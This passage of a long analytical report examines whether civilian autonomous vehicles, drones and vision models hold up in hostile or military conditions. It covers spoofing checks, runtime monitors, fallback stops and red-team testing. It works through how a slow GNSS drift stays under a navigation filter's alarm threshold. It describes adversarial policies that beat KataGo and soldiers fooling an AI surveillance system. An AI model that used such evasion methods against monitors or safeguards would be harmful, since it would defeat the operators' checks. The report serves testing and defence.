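Scaleout also tested a drone over snow at −18°C and reported that a small YOLO model, running on a computer that hobbyists can buy, processed about 30 images a second. That figure measures speed, so it can't be compared with Maven's 30% success rate in snow. Scaleout has also claimed that new sensor data can adapt a model from the desert to a city within a day, according to 24tv's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель*, a Ukrainian news story that cites Ars Technica. In the retraining formula above, a day separates a model that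 works half the time from one that works most of the time. An independent team could check the claim by measuring the model's accuracy in the city before and after the adaptation.

### Large pretrained models

Developers of large pretrained models hope to avoid much of this local work by training one model on so many places and tasks that few situations will be completely new to it. TIAMAT's hypothesis comes partly from the success of large language models, and several of its teams plan to build on models that combine images and language. Their robots' performance on unknown terrain will therefore test both these models and crude simulation.

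In the sonar experiment, a pretrained vision transformer, a newer type of image model that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, generally did better than older pretrained models and a simple classifier trained from scratch. But even with pretraining, the individual models did only moderately well on sonar images, which are very different from ordinary photographs.

Testers also struggle to know what is unfamiliar to a model that has learned from much of the internet. Vasankari cites research in which language models still answered medical questions correctly after researchers removed the images the questions were about. The models had apparently memorised the answers. A robot or driving model could do well on a public test for the same reason, so a fair test needs unpublished scenes.

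Such scenes are common on roads. Waymo relies on a large driving model, yet its cars drove into floodwater in 2026. According to the recall described earlier, a car might slow down before entering the water, which suggests that the software could detect something unusual and still respond wrongly. Training on more pictures of floods might not correct that fault.

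## Detecting a failure and falling back safely

An autonomous system can usually detect a sudden fault, such as a satellite-derived position that jumps by a kilometre, but it may miss an error that grows slowly. After detecting a fault, it needs a fallback that suits its surroundings. The usual fallback is to stop, which is often safe on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can create a greater danger than the original fault. An opponent can also trigger the fallback on purpose, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on robotaxis.

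### Checking a satellite position against a prediction

Navigation software can predict a vehicle's position from its last known position and its inertial sensors, then compare the prediction with the satellite receiver's reading. Engineers call the difference an "innovation", as ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, part of the manual for an open-source drone autopilot, explains. The software scales the difference by the error it expects:

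test value = |satellite position − predicted position| ÷ √(σ_s² + σ_p²)

Here σ_s is the typical error of the satellite position and σ_p is the typical error of the predicted position. If these are 4 metres and 3 metres, the combined expected error is 5 metres. A difference of 12 metres gives a test value of 2.4, and one of 40 metres gives 8. With an alarm threshold of 3, the software accepts the first reading and rejects the second.

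If errors follow a bell curve, a receiver that works normally will exceed 3 standard deviations about once in 370 readings. At one reading a second, that is a false alarm about every six minutes. Raising the threshold to 5 cuts false alarms to about one every 20 days but lets an attacker introduce larger errors without being detected. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) similarly sets the threshold for a check on the receiver's clock from an acceptable rate of false alarms, and assumes that the spoofer will design the attack around the test.

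### How a slow false drift escapes the check

The software blends each satellite reading it accepts into its own position estimate, so a spoofer who shifts the false position slowly can shift the estimate too.

Suppose the false position moves away from the true one at v metres per second, and each second the software corrects a share k of the difference. The difference grows until the correction keeps pace with the drift:

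k × difference = v, so difference = v ÷ k

With a drift of 0.5 metres per second and k = 0.2, the difference levels off at 2.5 metres. The test value is then 0.5, far below the threshold, yet after ten minutes the estimated position is almost 300 metres wrong. Ignoring random noise, the alarm would miss any drift slower than 3 metres per second, or slower than 5 metres per second if the threshold were 5.

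A crew that checked the flight log might see nothing unusual. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a scale on which good sensors typically score below 0.3 and the software rejects readings that score above 1. The drift in this example never exceeds a sixth of the alarm threshold. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) points out that the absence of an alarm means only that there is too little evidence of an attack.

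Engineers call the chance of such an undetected error "integrity risk". *Reliable GNSS Localization Against Multiple Faults Using a Particle Filter Framework* (2021) defines it as the probability that the position error exceeds a set limit while the monitoring software still treats the system as usable.

One remedy is to keep a separate estimate that receives no satellite corrections. The difference then grows with the drift speed multiplied by the elapsed time, as *Cyber-resilience for marine navigation by information fusion and change detection* (2022) shows. In the example, it would reach 15 metres, three times the expected error, after 30 seconds. But the error in an inertial estimate also grows, so the software must raise the alarm threshold over time. With the cheap accelerometer from the earlier example, which produces an error of 18 metres after a minute, the threshold always exceeds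 the false drift and the alarm never sounds. With an accelerometer 100 times more accurate, the software would detect the drift after about 30 seconds.

Real checks have also been slow. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites one that took 15 seconds to detect a false drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was off by 75 metres. Another, which used low-cost sensors, took three minutes. The paper proposes a more sensitive test based on the phase of the satellite signal, but ordinary vehicle receivers may not provide the data such tests need. Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*, found that many published methods won't work on smartphones because the necessary data isn't available. They also describe an experiment in which researchers led a driver up to one kilometre from the intended destination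 without the driver noticing.

If the software's prediction has drifted, it could reject correct satellite readings indefinitely. PX4, another open-source autopilot, avoids this by accepting a wider range of readings after repeated rejections, according to *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, an answer on its user forum. This allows it to accept a good signal again, but it might also accept a false signal that lasts long enough.

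### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can apply a similar check to images. Engineers record the values that a model computes from its training images, and the software then measures how far the values for a new image are from them. A large distance suggests the image is unlike anything in the training data.

But a model can also give wrong answers on familiar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of software that reads traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that it saw in training. A detector of unfamiliar images has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign, but it will probably miss the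 sign the model failed to learn, because that image is not unusual.

Some faults also produce data that looks normal. One of Hodge and colleagues' examples is a module that calculates temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 is plausible on both scales, but 20°C is mild and 20°F is well below freezing.

Frequent false alarms limit these detectors too. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the pictures from a camera taking 30 a second would produce 18 false alarms a minute. If the software waits for three flagged pictures in a row, and errors are independent, the average gap between false alarms rises to about nine hours. In practice the gap would be much shorter, because a strange reflection in one picture is usually still there in the next.

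*Resilient Control Loops in Autonomous Vehicles Under Adversarial Jamming* (Barajas, Jeardoe and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed limits on radio signal strength were prone to false alarms from background noise. The team instead trained a classifier on recordings with and without jamming, and required three positive results in a row. This is easier than recognising something new, because the training data included jamming. A published detection rate is of little use unless the testers also state which unfamiliar inputs they tried, because a detector that catches 95% of foreign road signs may still miss mud on the lens.

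### What a machine can do next

Each common fallback relies on something that may have failed as well.

| Fallback | What it relies on | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Brakes and a suitable place | The vehicle blocks others or becomes an easy target |
| Return | A correct position and enough energy | A false position leads it astray, or the route has closed |
| Wait | Energy, and a problem that passes | The battery runs out first |
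| Continue with fewer functions | Knowledge of what still works | The next stretch requires the missing function |
| Hand over to a simpler controller | Sensors that the controller can use | Conditions differ from those in the proof |

A drone that loses its radio link may fly home by satellite navigation. If one jammer blocks both signals, the drone loses this fallback along with the link.

Continuing with fewer functions is often a good compromise. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes proposals for smaller operating domains with stricter limits, such as a lower speed in freezing conditions.

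### A backup controller that engineers can verify

Engineers cannot yet fully verify realistic driving systems that rely on machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore recommends adding checks that operate while the vehicle is moving. The best-known design, called Simplex, has three parts, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes: a capable main controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In a car, the design works like this:

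1. The main controller proposes an action, such as continuing at 50 km/h.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the car safe after that action.
3. If it could, the car carries out the action. Otherwise the backup takes over, usually by braking.

The car starts in a position from which the backup can keep it safe, and the monitor accepts the main controller's actions only if they lead to another such position. Engineers therefore have to verify the monitor and the backup, but not the main controller.

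The guarantee restricts how the vehicle can drive. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use a lidar-based backup that is certain to detect an obstacle if

height ≥ k × distance + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The backup is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. If the car needs half a second to react and slows by 6 metres per second every second, it can stop in that distance from about 58 km/h. For an obstacle 30 centimetres high, the safe speed falls to 30 km/h. On a slippery road that halves the braking force, the safe speed for the taller obstacle falls to 43 km/h. A proof that assumes dry asphalt would therefore be wrong in mud. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time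 Identification*, address this sort of problem by recalculating the backup's safe limits as conditions change.

Bansal and colleagues tested their design in simulation. They recorded the main controller's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if nothing were there. The car hit an obstacle in its own lane in all ten runs without a backup and stopped every time with one. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the car finished only one run in ten with an older version of the backup, which braked even though the obstacle was not in the way. With the new version, which also uses the main controller's lane detection, the car finished seven runs in ten. In another simulator, the backup alerted the main controller to the obstacle and let it plan again before braking, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

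These tests took place in clear daylight without traffic. The proof assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, although Bansal and colleagues say it also covers obstacles moving away from the car. They leave crossing traffic and deliberate opponents as an open problem. The tests and proof are therefore better evidence of how the design handles software errors than of how it handles attacks.

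Most such designs also protect the vehicle rather than its mission, as *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. A supply truck that brakes for every doubtful object may avoid collisions but never deliver its supplies.

### Is it safe to stop?

Regulations require an automated vehicle that can no longer drive safely to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a stop. According to Kröger and Brettin, this condition is the state with the least risk available at that moment, but that risk may still be too high to accept. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a vehicle has to assess its surroundings to minimise risk, so stopping blindly does not qualify.

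Speed is one reason, because a driver who notices a stationary car from 100 metres away has nine seconds to react at 40 km/h but only three at 120 km/h. Suppose a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being hit each minute and must wait 20 minutes for help. If moving to the hard shoulder carries a 0.2% risk, the car should move, because the total risk of waiting is about 1%. On a quiet street, where the risk of waiting might be one in a million per minute, it should stay where it is. These risks are invented, and the person who decides will rarely know the real ones. Kröger and Brettin also warn that the remote operator could lose contact halfway through the move, or that a damaged car could swerve into a faster lane.

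Kröger and Brettin list a broken radio link among nearly 30 reasons for an emergency stop, and they report that an international standard requires human involvement before the vehicle drives on. A car that stops because it has lost contact may therefore have to wait for someone to reach it in person. Kröger and Brettin suggest keeping automated cars off roads where an emergency stop would be unacceptably dangerous. Unlike a robotaxi company, an army or rescue service often cannot choose its roads.

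A stopped car can also endanger people far from it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting until emergency workers moved the car by hand. During severe weather in the same city in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over where they partly blocked traffic, including near a ramp. In an evacuation, one such car could block the only open lane, and many could fail at once, as in the San Francisco backlog.

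Pulling over can cause harm too. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her as it tried to pull over. Leaving traffic is a reasonable general rule, but the software did not recognise that she was underneath the car.

A drone cannot safely switch off in flight. A multirotor can hover only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so both need somewhere to land. A ground vehicle that stops under fire is easier to hit, and on a narrow road it can trap the vehicles behind it.

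### Traffic cones as an attack on the fallback

In July 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. The cars stayed where they were until somebody removed the cones. The group opposed an expansion of driverless taxi services that a state regulator was about to consider.

The activists stopped the cars by putting a cone on the bonnet, without hacking the software or deceiving the sensors. The cone is a real and unusual object, and stopping for it is reasonable, so better object recognition alone would not have solved the problem, though it might defeat a sticker that hides a stop sign. A company could program its cars to ignore objects on the bonnet, but then a car might drive off with a person on it.

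Stopping a car takes less effort than freeing it, which favours the attacker. If one person can stop a car every minute and the company needs 20 minutes to free each one, about 20 cars will be out of service at any time. In San Francisco the company could send staff and call the police. On a supply route in a war, nobody may be able to remove the obstruction, and the enemy can attack the people who try.

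Military mission planners therefore have to decide beforehand when a vehicle may keep moving despite an unexplained object. Letting the vehicle push slowly through light obstacles makes it harder to stop with a cone, but also more dangerous to a civilian who steps in front of it. A crew could choose a different rule for each route, so that vehicles still stop on roads with many civilians.

### When several safeguards fail together

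Suppose a vehicle has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 uses. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million uses (0.01³). Now suppose that one use in 1,000 brings an event, such as a power failure, that disables all three. With c as the chance of that event and p as each safeguard's own failure rate:

joint failure rate = c + (1 − c) × p³ = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001

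The three safeguards now fail together about once in 1,000 uses, a thousand times as often as first calculated. Many obvious improvements make almost no difference.

| Change | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Make each safeguard ten times more reliable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a fourth that the same event disables | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Add a fourth that survives the event and fails once in 100 uses | About 1 in 100,000 |

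An opponent who discovers the shared weakness can make c much larger than the natural rate of power failures or storms.

In a radio experiment by Barajas and colleagues, a small robot kept a spare Wi-Fi connection open in a second frequency band and switched to it when the detector reported jamming. Switching restored contact in an average of 141 milliseconds and cut the robot's deviation from its planned path by 78.9%, compared with a robot that had to disconnect one radio and reconnect it in the other band. But both connections ran through the same router, so a fault there would have disabled both. The team also notes that a persistent jammer could follow the robot from one band to the other.

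Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's results. But both use the same camera and lidar data, so mud or a deliberate attack could affect both at once. The researchers exclude this possibility from their proof by assuming that the sensors work. The drone routes that Gaiewski and colleagues planned have a similar weakness, because they differ in order and timing but use the same paths between places. A defence that stays beside one of those paths could threaten every drone that passes.

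### What real diversity costs

To find shared weaknesses, engineers can trace each safeguard back to its power supply, sensors, software, training data and supplier. If two safeguards share any of these, a single fault could disable both. A second camera of the same model helps if one lens breaks, but not in fog. A camera and a radar work better in fog, though they may still share a battery or a computer. Kröger and Brettin cite experience from nuclear power stations, where adding identical equipment could not make failures of vital safety systems extremely rare. The operators needed equipment of different designs, such as different types of diesel generator for emergency power.

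The same applies to fleets. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a condition that disables one machine will probably disable all others with the same equipment and behaviour. Suppose ten identical camera drones can inspect 100 buildings an hour in clear air but none in smoke. If half of them carried thermal cameras instead, the fleet might inspect 80 in clear air and 30 in smoke. The mixed fleet would also need more kinds of spare parts and more crew training.

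Weight matters most on small drones. With the same propellers, the power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5. Adding a 100-gram sensor to a one-kilogram drone raises hovering power by about 15%. If the drone previously used 150 watts and the sensor draws 10, a 30-minute flight shrinks to about 25 minutes. A car or truck can carry the same sensor with little effect on its range.

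Extra equipment also reduces the number of machines a buyer can afford. If a drone costs $500 and a second navigation sensor costs $200, a budget of $3,500 buys seven drones without the sensor or five with it. The sensor has to make each drone 1.4 times as likely to succeed to produce the same number of successful missions. It may easily do so where jamming is heavy, but elsewhere the army might do better with two more drones. However, if all seven drones depend on the same satellite signal, one jammer could stop them all.

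## Do tests in safe surroundings predict performance in hostile ones?

Tests in safe surroundings often predict which of several systems will do best in an unfamiliar place, but they poorly predict how any of them will perform against an opponent. The clearest measurements come from the board game Go, where a program far stronger than any human lost over 97% of its games to an attacker that amateurs could beat. DARPA's SABER programme plans to attack self-driving vehicles and drones in realistic conditions, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

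### What a clean record proves

Suppose a truck completes n test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A record of 300 clean runs supports a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 clean runs support a rate below 0.1%. One failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

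The rule holds only if the test runs resemble the truck's runs in use. Three hundred laps of a dry track on one afternoon provide much less evidence than 300 trips on different roads in different weather. Testers can choose roads and weather in the proportions the truck will meet, but they cannot do the same for an opponent, who picks the conditions after seeing what the truck does badly.

For example, a truck might always fail when it meets one unusual arrangement of objects, which occurs by chance on one run in 100,000. A test of 300 runs has a 99.7% chance of missing it. A million runs would include about ten failures, and the testers would correctly put the failure rate at 1 in 100,000. But as with the delivery drone, that rate doesn't predict how often the truck will fail once an opponent can create the arrangement at will. Engineers could use the ten failures to find and fix the cause,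 but the opponent would then need only one other arrangement that makes the truck fail and never came up in testing.

Testers can apply the same rule to deliberate attacks. If a red team fails in all 300 attempts, that team's chance of success with that equipment is probably below 1% per attempt. An opponent with a 1% chance per attempt who can try 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

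Testing with random disturbances cannot replace testing with a red team. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested how programs that had learned simple games performed when some of their available moves were removed. An adversary that chose which moves to remove had 2.2 times the effect of random removal in a small version of poker with 50 possible states, and 4.8 times the effect in a version with 5,531 states. These games are tiny, and an enemy can seldom remove a vehicle's options so precisely, but a field trial in which sensors fail at random could underestimate the effect of a deliberate attack for the same reason.

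### When good results carry over

Testers have an easier task when the surroundings change and nobody is trying to cause errors. Miller, Taori and colleagues compared many image-recognition models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), using both familiar images and images that differed in some way, such as satellite pictures from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Models that did better on the familiar images usually did better on the new ones too. The relation was close to a straight line:

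z_new = a × z_old + b

Here z expresses an accuracy as a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The values of a and b depend on the two sets of images. If a is 1 and b is −0.6, models that score 80%, 90% and 95% on familiar images will score about 60%, 75% and 85% on the new ones.

A buyer could therefore use tests at home to choose between models. But to predict the chosen model's accuracy abroad, the buyer would also need to know a and b, which means testing at least a few models there.

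The relation was weak in some of the data that Miller and colleagues used, including tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Teney, Lin and colleagues later found real datasets in which it reversed, so that models with higher scores on familiar data did worse on new data (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). This can happen when a model relies on a clue that is useful only in the familiar data. If most army lorries in the training pictures stand on dirt tracks, a model that treats dirt as a sign of a lorry will be more accurate on similar pictures but less accurate in a town. Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because they compared too narrow a selection of models.

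Nobody in these studies picked the new images to make the models fail. An opponent would look for clues like the dirt track and remove or fake them.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman Go program

Go allows a cleaner test, because researchers can measure both a program's average skill and its results against an attacker. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an attacking program by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had access to the output of KataGo's neural network for any position, but not to the network's weights. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

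The attacker first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. The team blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained another attacker, which won by getting KataGo to leave a large ring of its own stones undefended until it was too late to save them.

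The ring attack won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions before each move. Training the attack took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

KataGo beats professionals, both attackers beat KataGo, and human amateurs beat both attackers, so no single ranking by skill could have predicted the results. If KataGo had won all of 1,000 games against professionals, the 3/n rule would have put its chance of losing below 0.3%. That estimate would have been correct for professionals who play normally but far too low for either attacker.

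People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo without a computer's help, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. Although finding the weakness took a great deal of computing, a person who had learned the pattern could exploit it. If military systems have similar weaknesses, a well-equipped laboratory could find one and teach ordinary soldiers to exploit it.

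David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives a likely cause in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of later work. KataGo learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, but rings of this kind rarely arise in such games, so it had too few examples to learn from. In this respect, the ring is much like the truck's unusual arrangement of objects.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was Wu's earlier addition of hand-made ring positions to KataGo's training. For the second, the researchers put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker searched for a weakness and KataGo then learned to resist it. For the third, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's older type of network was causing the vulnerability. They then trained new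 attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Search per move (KataGo's "visits") | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
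| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round program could easily have passed an ordinary security test based on known attacks, because with a moderate amount of search it usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. Yet the separately trained attacker beat it in 81% of games, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

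The defences did make attacks harder. When the nine-round program searched eight times as many positions, the same attacker won only about 4% of games and did no better with further training. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against an attack that never changes takes little computing. Finding new attacks to train against took 18 times as much computing as the defensive training.

Tseng and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in April 2025 with the same conclusion, and nobody appears to have shown since that a Go program can withstand newly trained attackers. They suggest, among other things, training against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of the program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that methods of this kind made programs harder to exploit in a two-player game. But programs trained by one standard method still lost more than 90%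 of the time to an opponent trained to beat them.

Tseng and colleagues think that open-ended tasks in the real world will be harder to defend than Go. They have good reasons, because Go allows few legal moves and Go programs always train against an opponent. But the Go attackers could practise against an exact copy of their target as often as they liked, whereas an enemy has to capture a drone or build a substitute, and each physical attempt takes time. An autonomous truck may also have a second sensor or a person watching. The Go results show that a system can be very skilled on average and still have a weakness that takes little effort to exploit, but they don't show that every truck has a weakness its enemy has the means to find.

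### A week to adapt, months to test

Ukrainian drone operators interviewed by CSIS estimated that tricking an AI model takes less than a week, but they did not say how many cases they had in mind or how badly the models performed afterwards. Even if it usually took a month, American test ranges would struggle to keep up.

The United States has extensive test ranges, such as White Sands in New Mexico. Chris Bonzagni, a former manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, told CSIS that drone makers have great difficulty getting access to them, especially for tests that involve jamming. Companies that also sell to civilians often face months of delay and prohibitive costs, and they may wait several more months to return for another test. If the wait is 13 weeks and the enemy adapts in one, the enemy can change tactics about 13 times between tests.

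Ukraine has simplified access to its test ranges. One of them, Iron Range, is meant to give manufacturers quick feedback while they are still designing a product. Manufacturers also mentioned a "Donetsk Zone" with shell craters, hills and flat ground, where they can test equipment on terrain like that at the front.

Many Ukrainian units also have workshops on the front line, some in the trenches. Engineers there can watch a drone in use and update its software without sending it back to a factory. Soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that working together also corrects engineers' tendency to add unnecessary features, including AI, and soldiers' tendency to ask for complicated systems like the ones they already know.

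Front-line workshops produce fast feedback but poor statistics. When a drone fails to return, the crew may not know whether jamming, the software or the pilot was responsible, and they can't repeat the flight without the enemy to find out. Staff at a test range can repeat a flight, but only against attacks they know about. CSIS therefore proposes short tests of American drones in battlefield-like conditions in Ukraine, after which the best would spend one to three months with front-line units, with a product manager nearby to pass on problems. It cites the losses over the Kharkiv forests, soon after tests in the United States, as one reason.

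American delays may be avoidable. In May 2026 the US Army brought 600 people and 50 companies to Fort Carson in Colorado to connect drones, sensors and weapons from different makers, according to Military Times' *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (2026). Within 30 days the Army began giving the results to troops under US Central Command. However, the event worked on getting machines to exchange data, which is a different problem from stopping an enemy from deceiving them.

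### SABER's attacks on vehicles and drones

SABER is DARPA's response to the lack of realistic attack tests described earlier. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also writes in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that the Pentagon has no testing ground where a red team could combine physical and digital attacks on an AI system.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with up-to-date tools for physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks will assess battlefield systems more effectively than one without those tools. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that people have focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

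Combining a disguise with jamming matters because jamming can cut off the operator who would have caught the software's errors. If a disguise fools a drone's software 20% of the time and the operator notices 90% of these errors, jamming the link raises the disguise's success rate from 2% to 20%. A team that tested the disguise and the jamming separately would miss this increase.

The programme lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving off-road vehicle, then nine months attacking a drone on reconnaissance and strike missions. The last two months are for writing up the lessons. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of at least seven days, at the end of months one, three, six and nine. The red team's knowledge of its target ranges from full to almost none, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for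 Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the θs are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective red team. DARPA wants R to be 10%, 20% and 40% higher in the second, third and fourth experiments than in the first.

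R can rise without attacks becoming more damaging. Suppose the vehicle normally averages 10 metres per second and slows to 6 under attack, so P is 0.6. If time T is 0.5, cost C is 0.3 and the weights are equal, R is about 2.1. If the team then halves T and C, R rises to 3.0 and meets the 40% target, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Readers of the results would need to see P, T and C separately.

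The published plan also compares the red team with its own first attempt, when DARPA expects it to have little or no capability. The team is likely to improve somewhat from practice alone, so to test the hypothesis properly, DARPA would need a second team with the same practice time but without the special tools.

DARPA planned to start SABER in early November 2025, so the ground exercise would end around the end of November 2026. But Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for SABER, announced its two-year contract only in May 2026. If the 24 months began then, the ground exercise will run until about May 2027. Much of the work is classified and DARPA must approve any publication, so the lack of public results is not evidence that the attacks succeeded or failed.

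### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would measure performance with and without an attack, and then again after each side had responded to the other. For a supply truck, the results might look like these invented ones:

| Conditions | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| No interference | 38 |
| Random faults | 35 |
| Red team's first attack | 20 |
| Same attack, after developers had two weeks to respond | 34 |
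| New attack, after the red team had one more week | 24 |

Without the interference-free runs as a baseline, a reader might blame the attack for failures that mud or a faulty sensor would have caused anyway. Where possible, testers should also include a harmless imitation of the attack, such as the control patterns in the roof decal experiment.

The test report should state what the red team knew about the truck, what equipment it had, and how much time and money it spent. A truck that withstands a week of attacks using equipment from a hardware shop may still fail against attackers who have a year and a captured truck to study.

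A test report should also count every attempt, including failures during preparation. If a red team tries 20 useless disguises and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A report that mentioned only that disguise would make the truck look much more vulnerable than it is.

The last two rows of the table matter most to a buyer. The developers stopped most of the first attack, but the red team recovered much of its advantage in a week. Ending the report at 34 successes would have repeated the mistake of testing the Go program only against old attackers. SABER's plan covers the attacker's access, time and cost as well as the baseline, but not improvements to the vehicle's defences. The red team will share what it learns with the developers, but DARPA has not promised to test their response.

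Forty runs are enough to show that the first attack works, since a fall from 38 successes to 20 is very unlikely to be luck. But the difference between 20 and 24 successes is too small, with so few runs, to show that the truck ended up doing better than it did under the first attack. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 50% and 60%, testers would need about 390 runs of each kind, which few armies could afford with real vehicles. Testers could do most of the runs in simulation and use the field runs to check whether the simulation is right.

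Publishing the details of a successful attack would help real opponents, but an army could keep those details secret and still publish the number of runs, the baseline and a broad description of the red team's means.

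## Which capabilities carry over to harsher use?

Chips, sensors and basic flight control carry over from civilian machines to harsher use with little change. Vision models, mapping software and simulators need retraining or redesign. Detailed street maps lose most of their value when roads change, as does remote assistance when the link fails. Few published tests of civilian machines include an opponent, so most of the evidence comes from companies that have moved all or part of a product into military use.

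A company can transfer a component, such as a chip, or a whole system, such as a finished drone. It can also bring its ability to revise the product when conditions change, which depends on its engineers, its contact with users and how fast it can test and release updates. These do not always go together, since a drone with a good chip can still fail.

### The layers compared

| Layer | Carries over largely as it is | Carries over after retraining or redesign | Depends on supports that are gone |
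|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chips and memory | – | Cloud services |
| Sensing | Cameras and motion sensors | Pretrained vision models | – |
| Locating itself | Inertial navigation | Software that builds a map on the move | Detailed street maps |
| Predicting others | Physical limits, such as braking distance | – | Road users who obey traffic rules |
| Planning | – | Rules for lost contact | Remote assistance over mobile networks |
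| Acting | Flight control | Driving control on loose ground | – |
| Development | – | Simulation tools | – |

Flight control carries over well because gravity and air are the same in war. For example, the Molniya is a cheap Russian attack drone. According to Bondar, it has a simple foam and plywood body and relies heavily on ordinary civilian electronics, yet Russian crews reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025. Driving is harder to transfer because a truck's grip changes with the ground.

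Mapping software belongs in the middle column because it has carried over to harsher use but needed improvement. Bennett and Vance's *Can America make drones* describes a small plane that flew itself through an underground car park in a 2012 video, using a laser scanner and the processor from a cheap laptop. One of its developers, Adam Bry, now runs the drone maker Skydio and says the same basic technology helps drones fly without GPS in Ukraine. But Skydio had to improve its software before its cameras could navigate from greater heights.

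Vision models need retraining even when the objects are familiar. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, West, Keene and colleagues describe an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. The software had learned what people look like when they walk. West and colleagues argue that retraining it on the new images would have stopped the same tricks on later days. That is plausible, but nobody tried it in the exercise, and the Marines could have invented other tricks.

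Simulation tools are in the middle column because engineers can reuse a program that calculates motion and sensor readings, but must replace its city streets and careful drivers with rough ground and an opponent. This placement is provisional because the Carnegie Mellon project on bad-weather data for Oshkosh trucks, which takes this approach, has no published comparison with real data.

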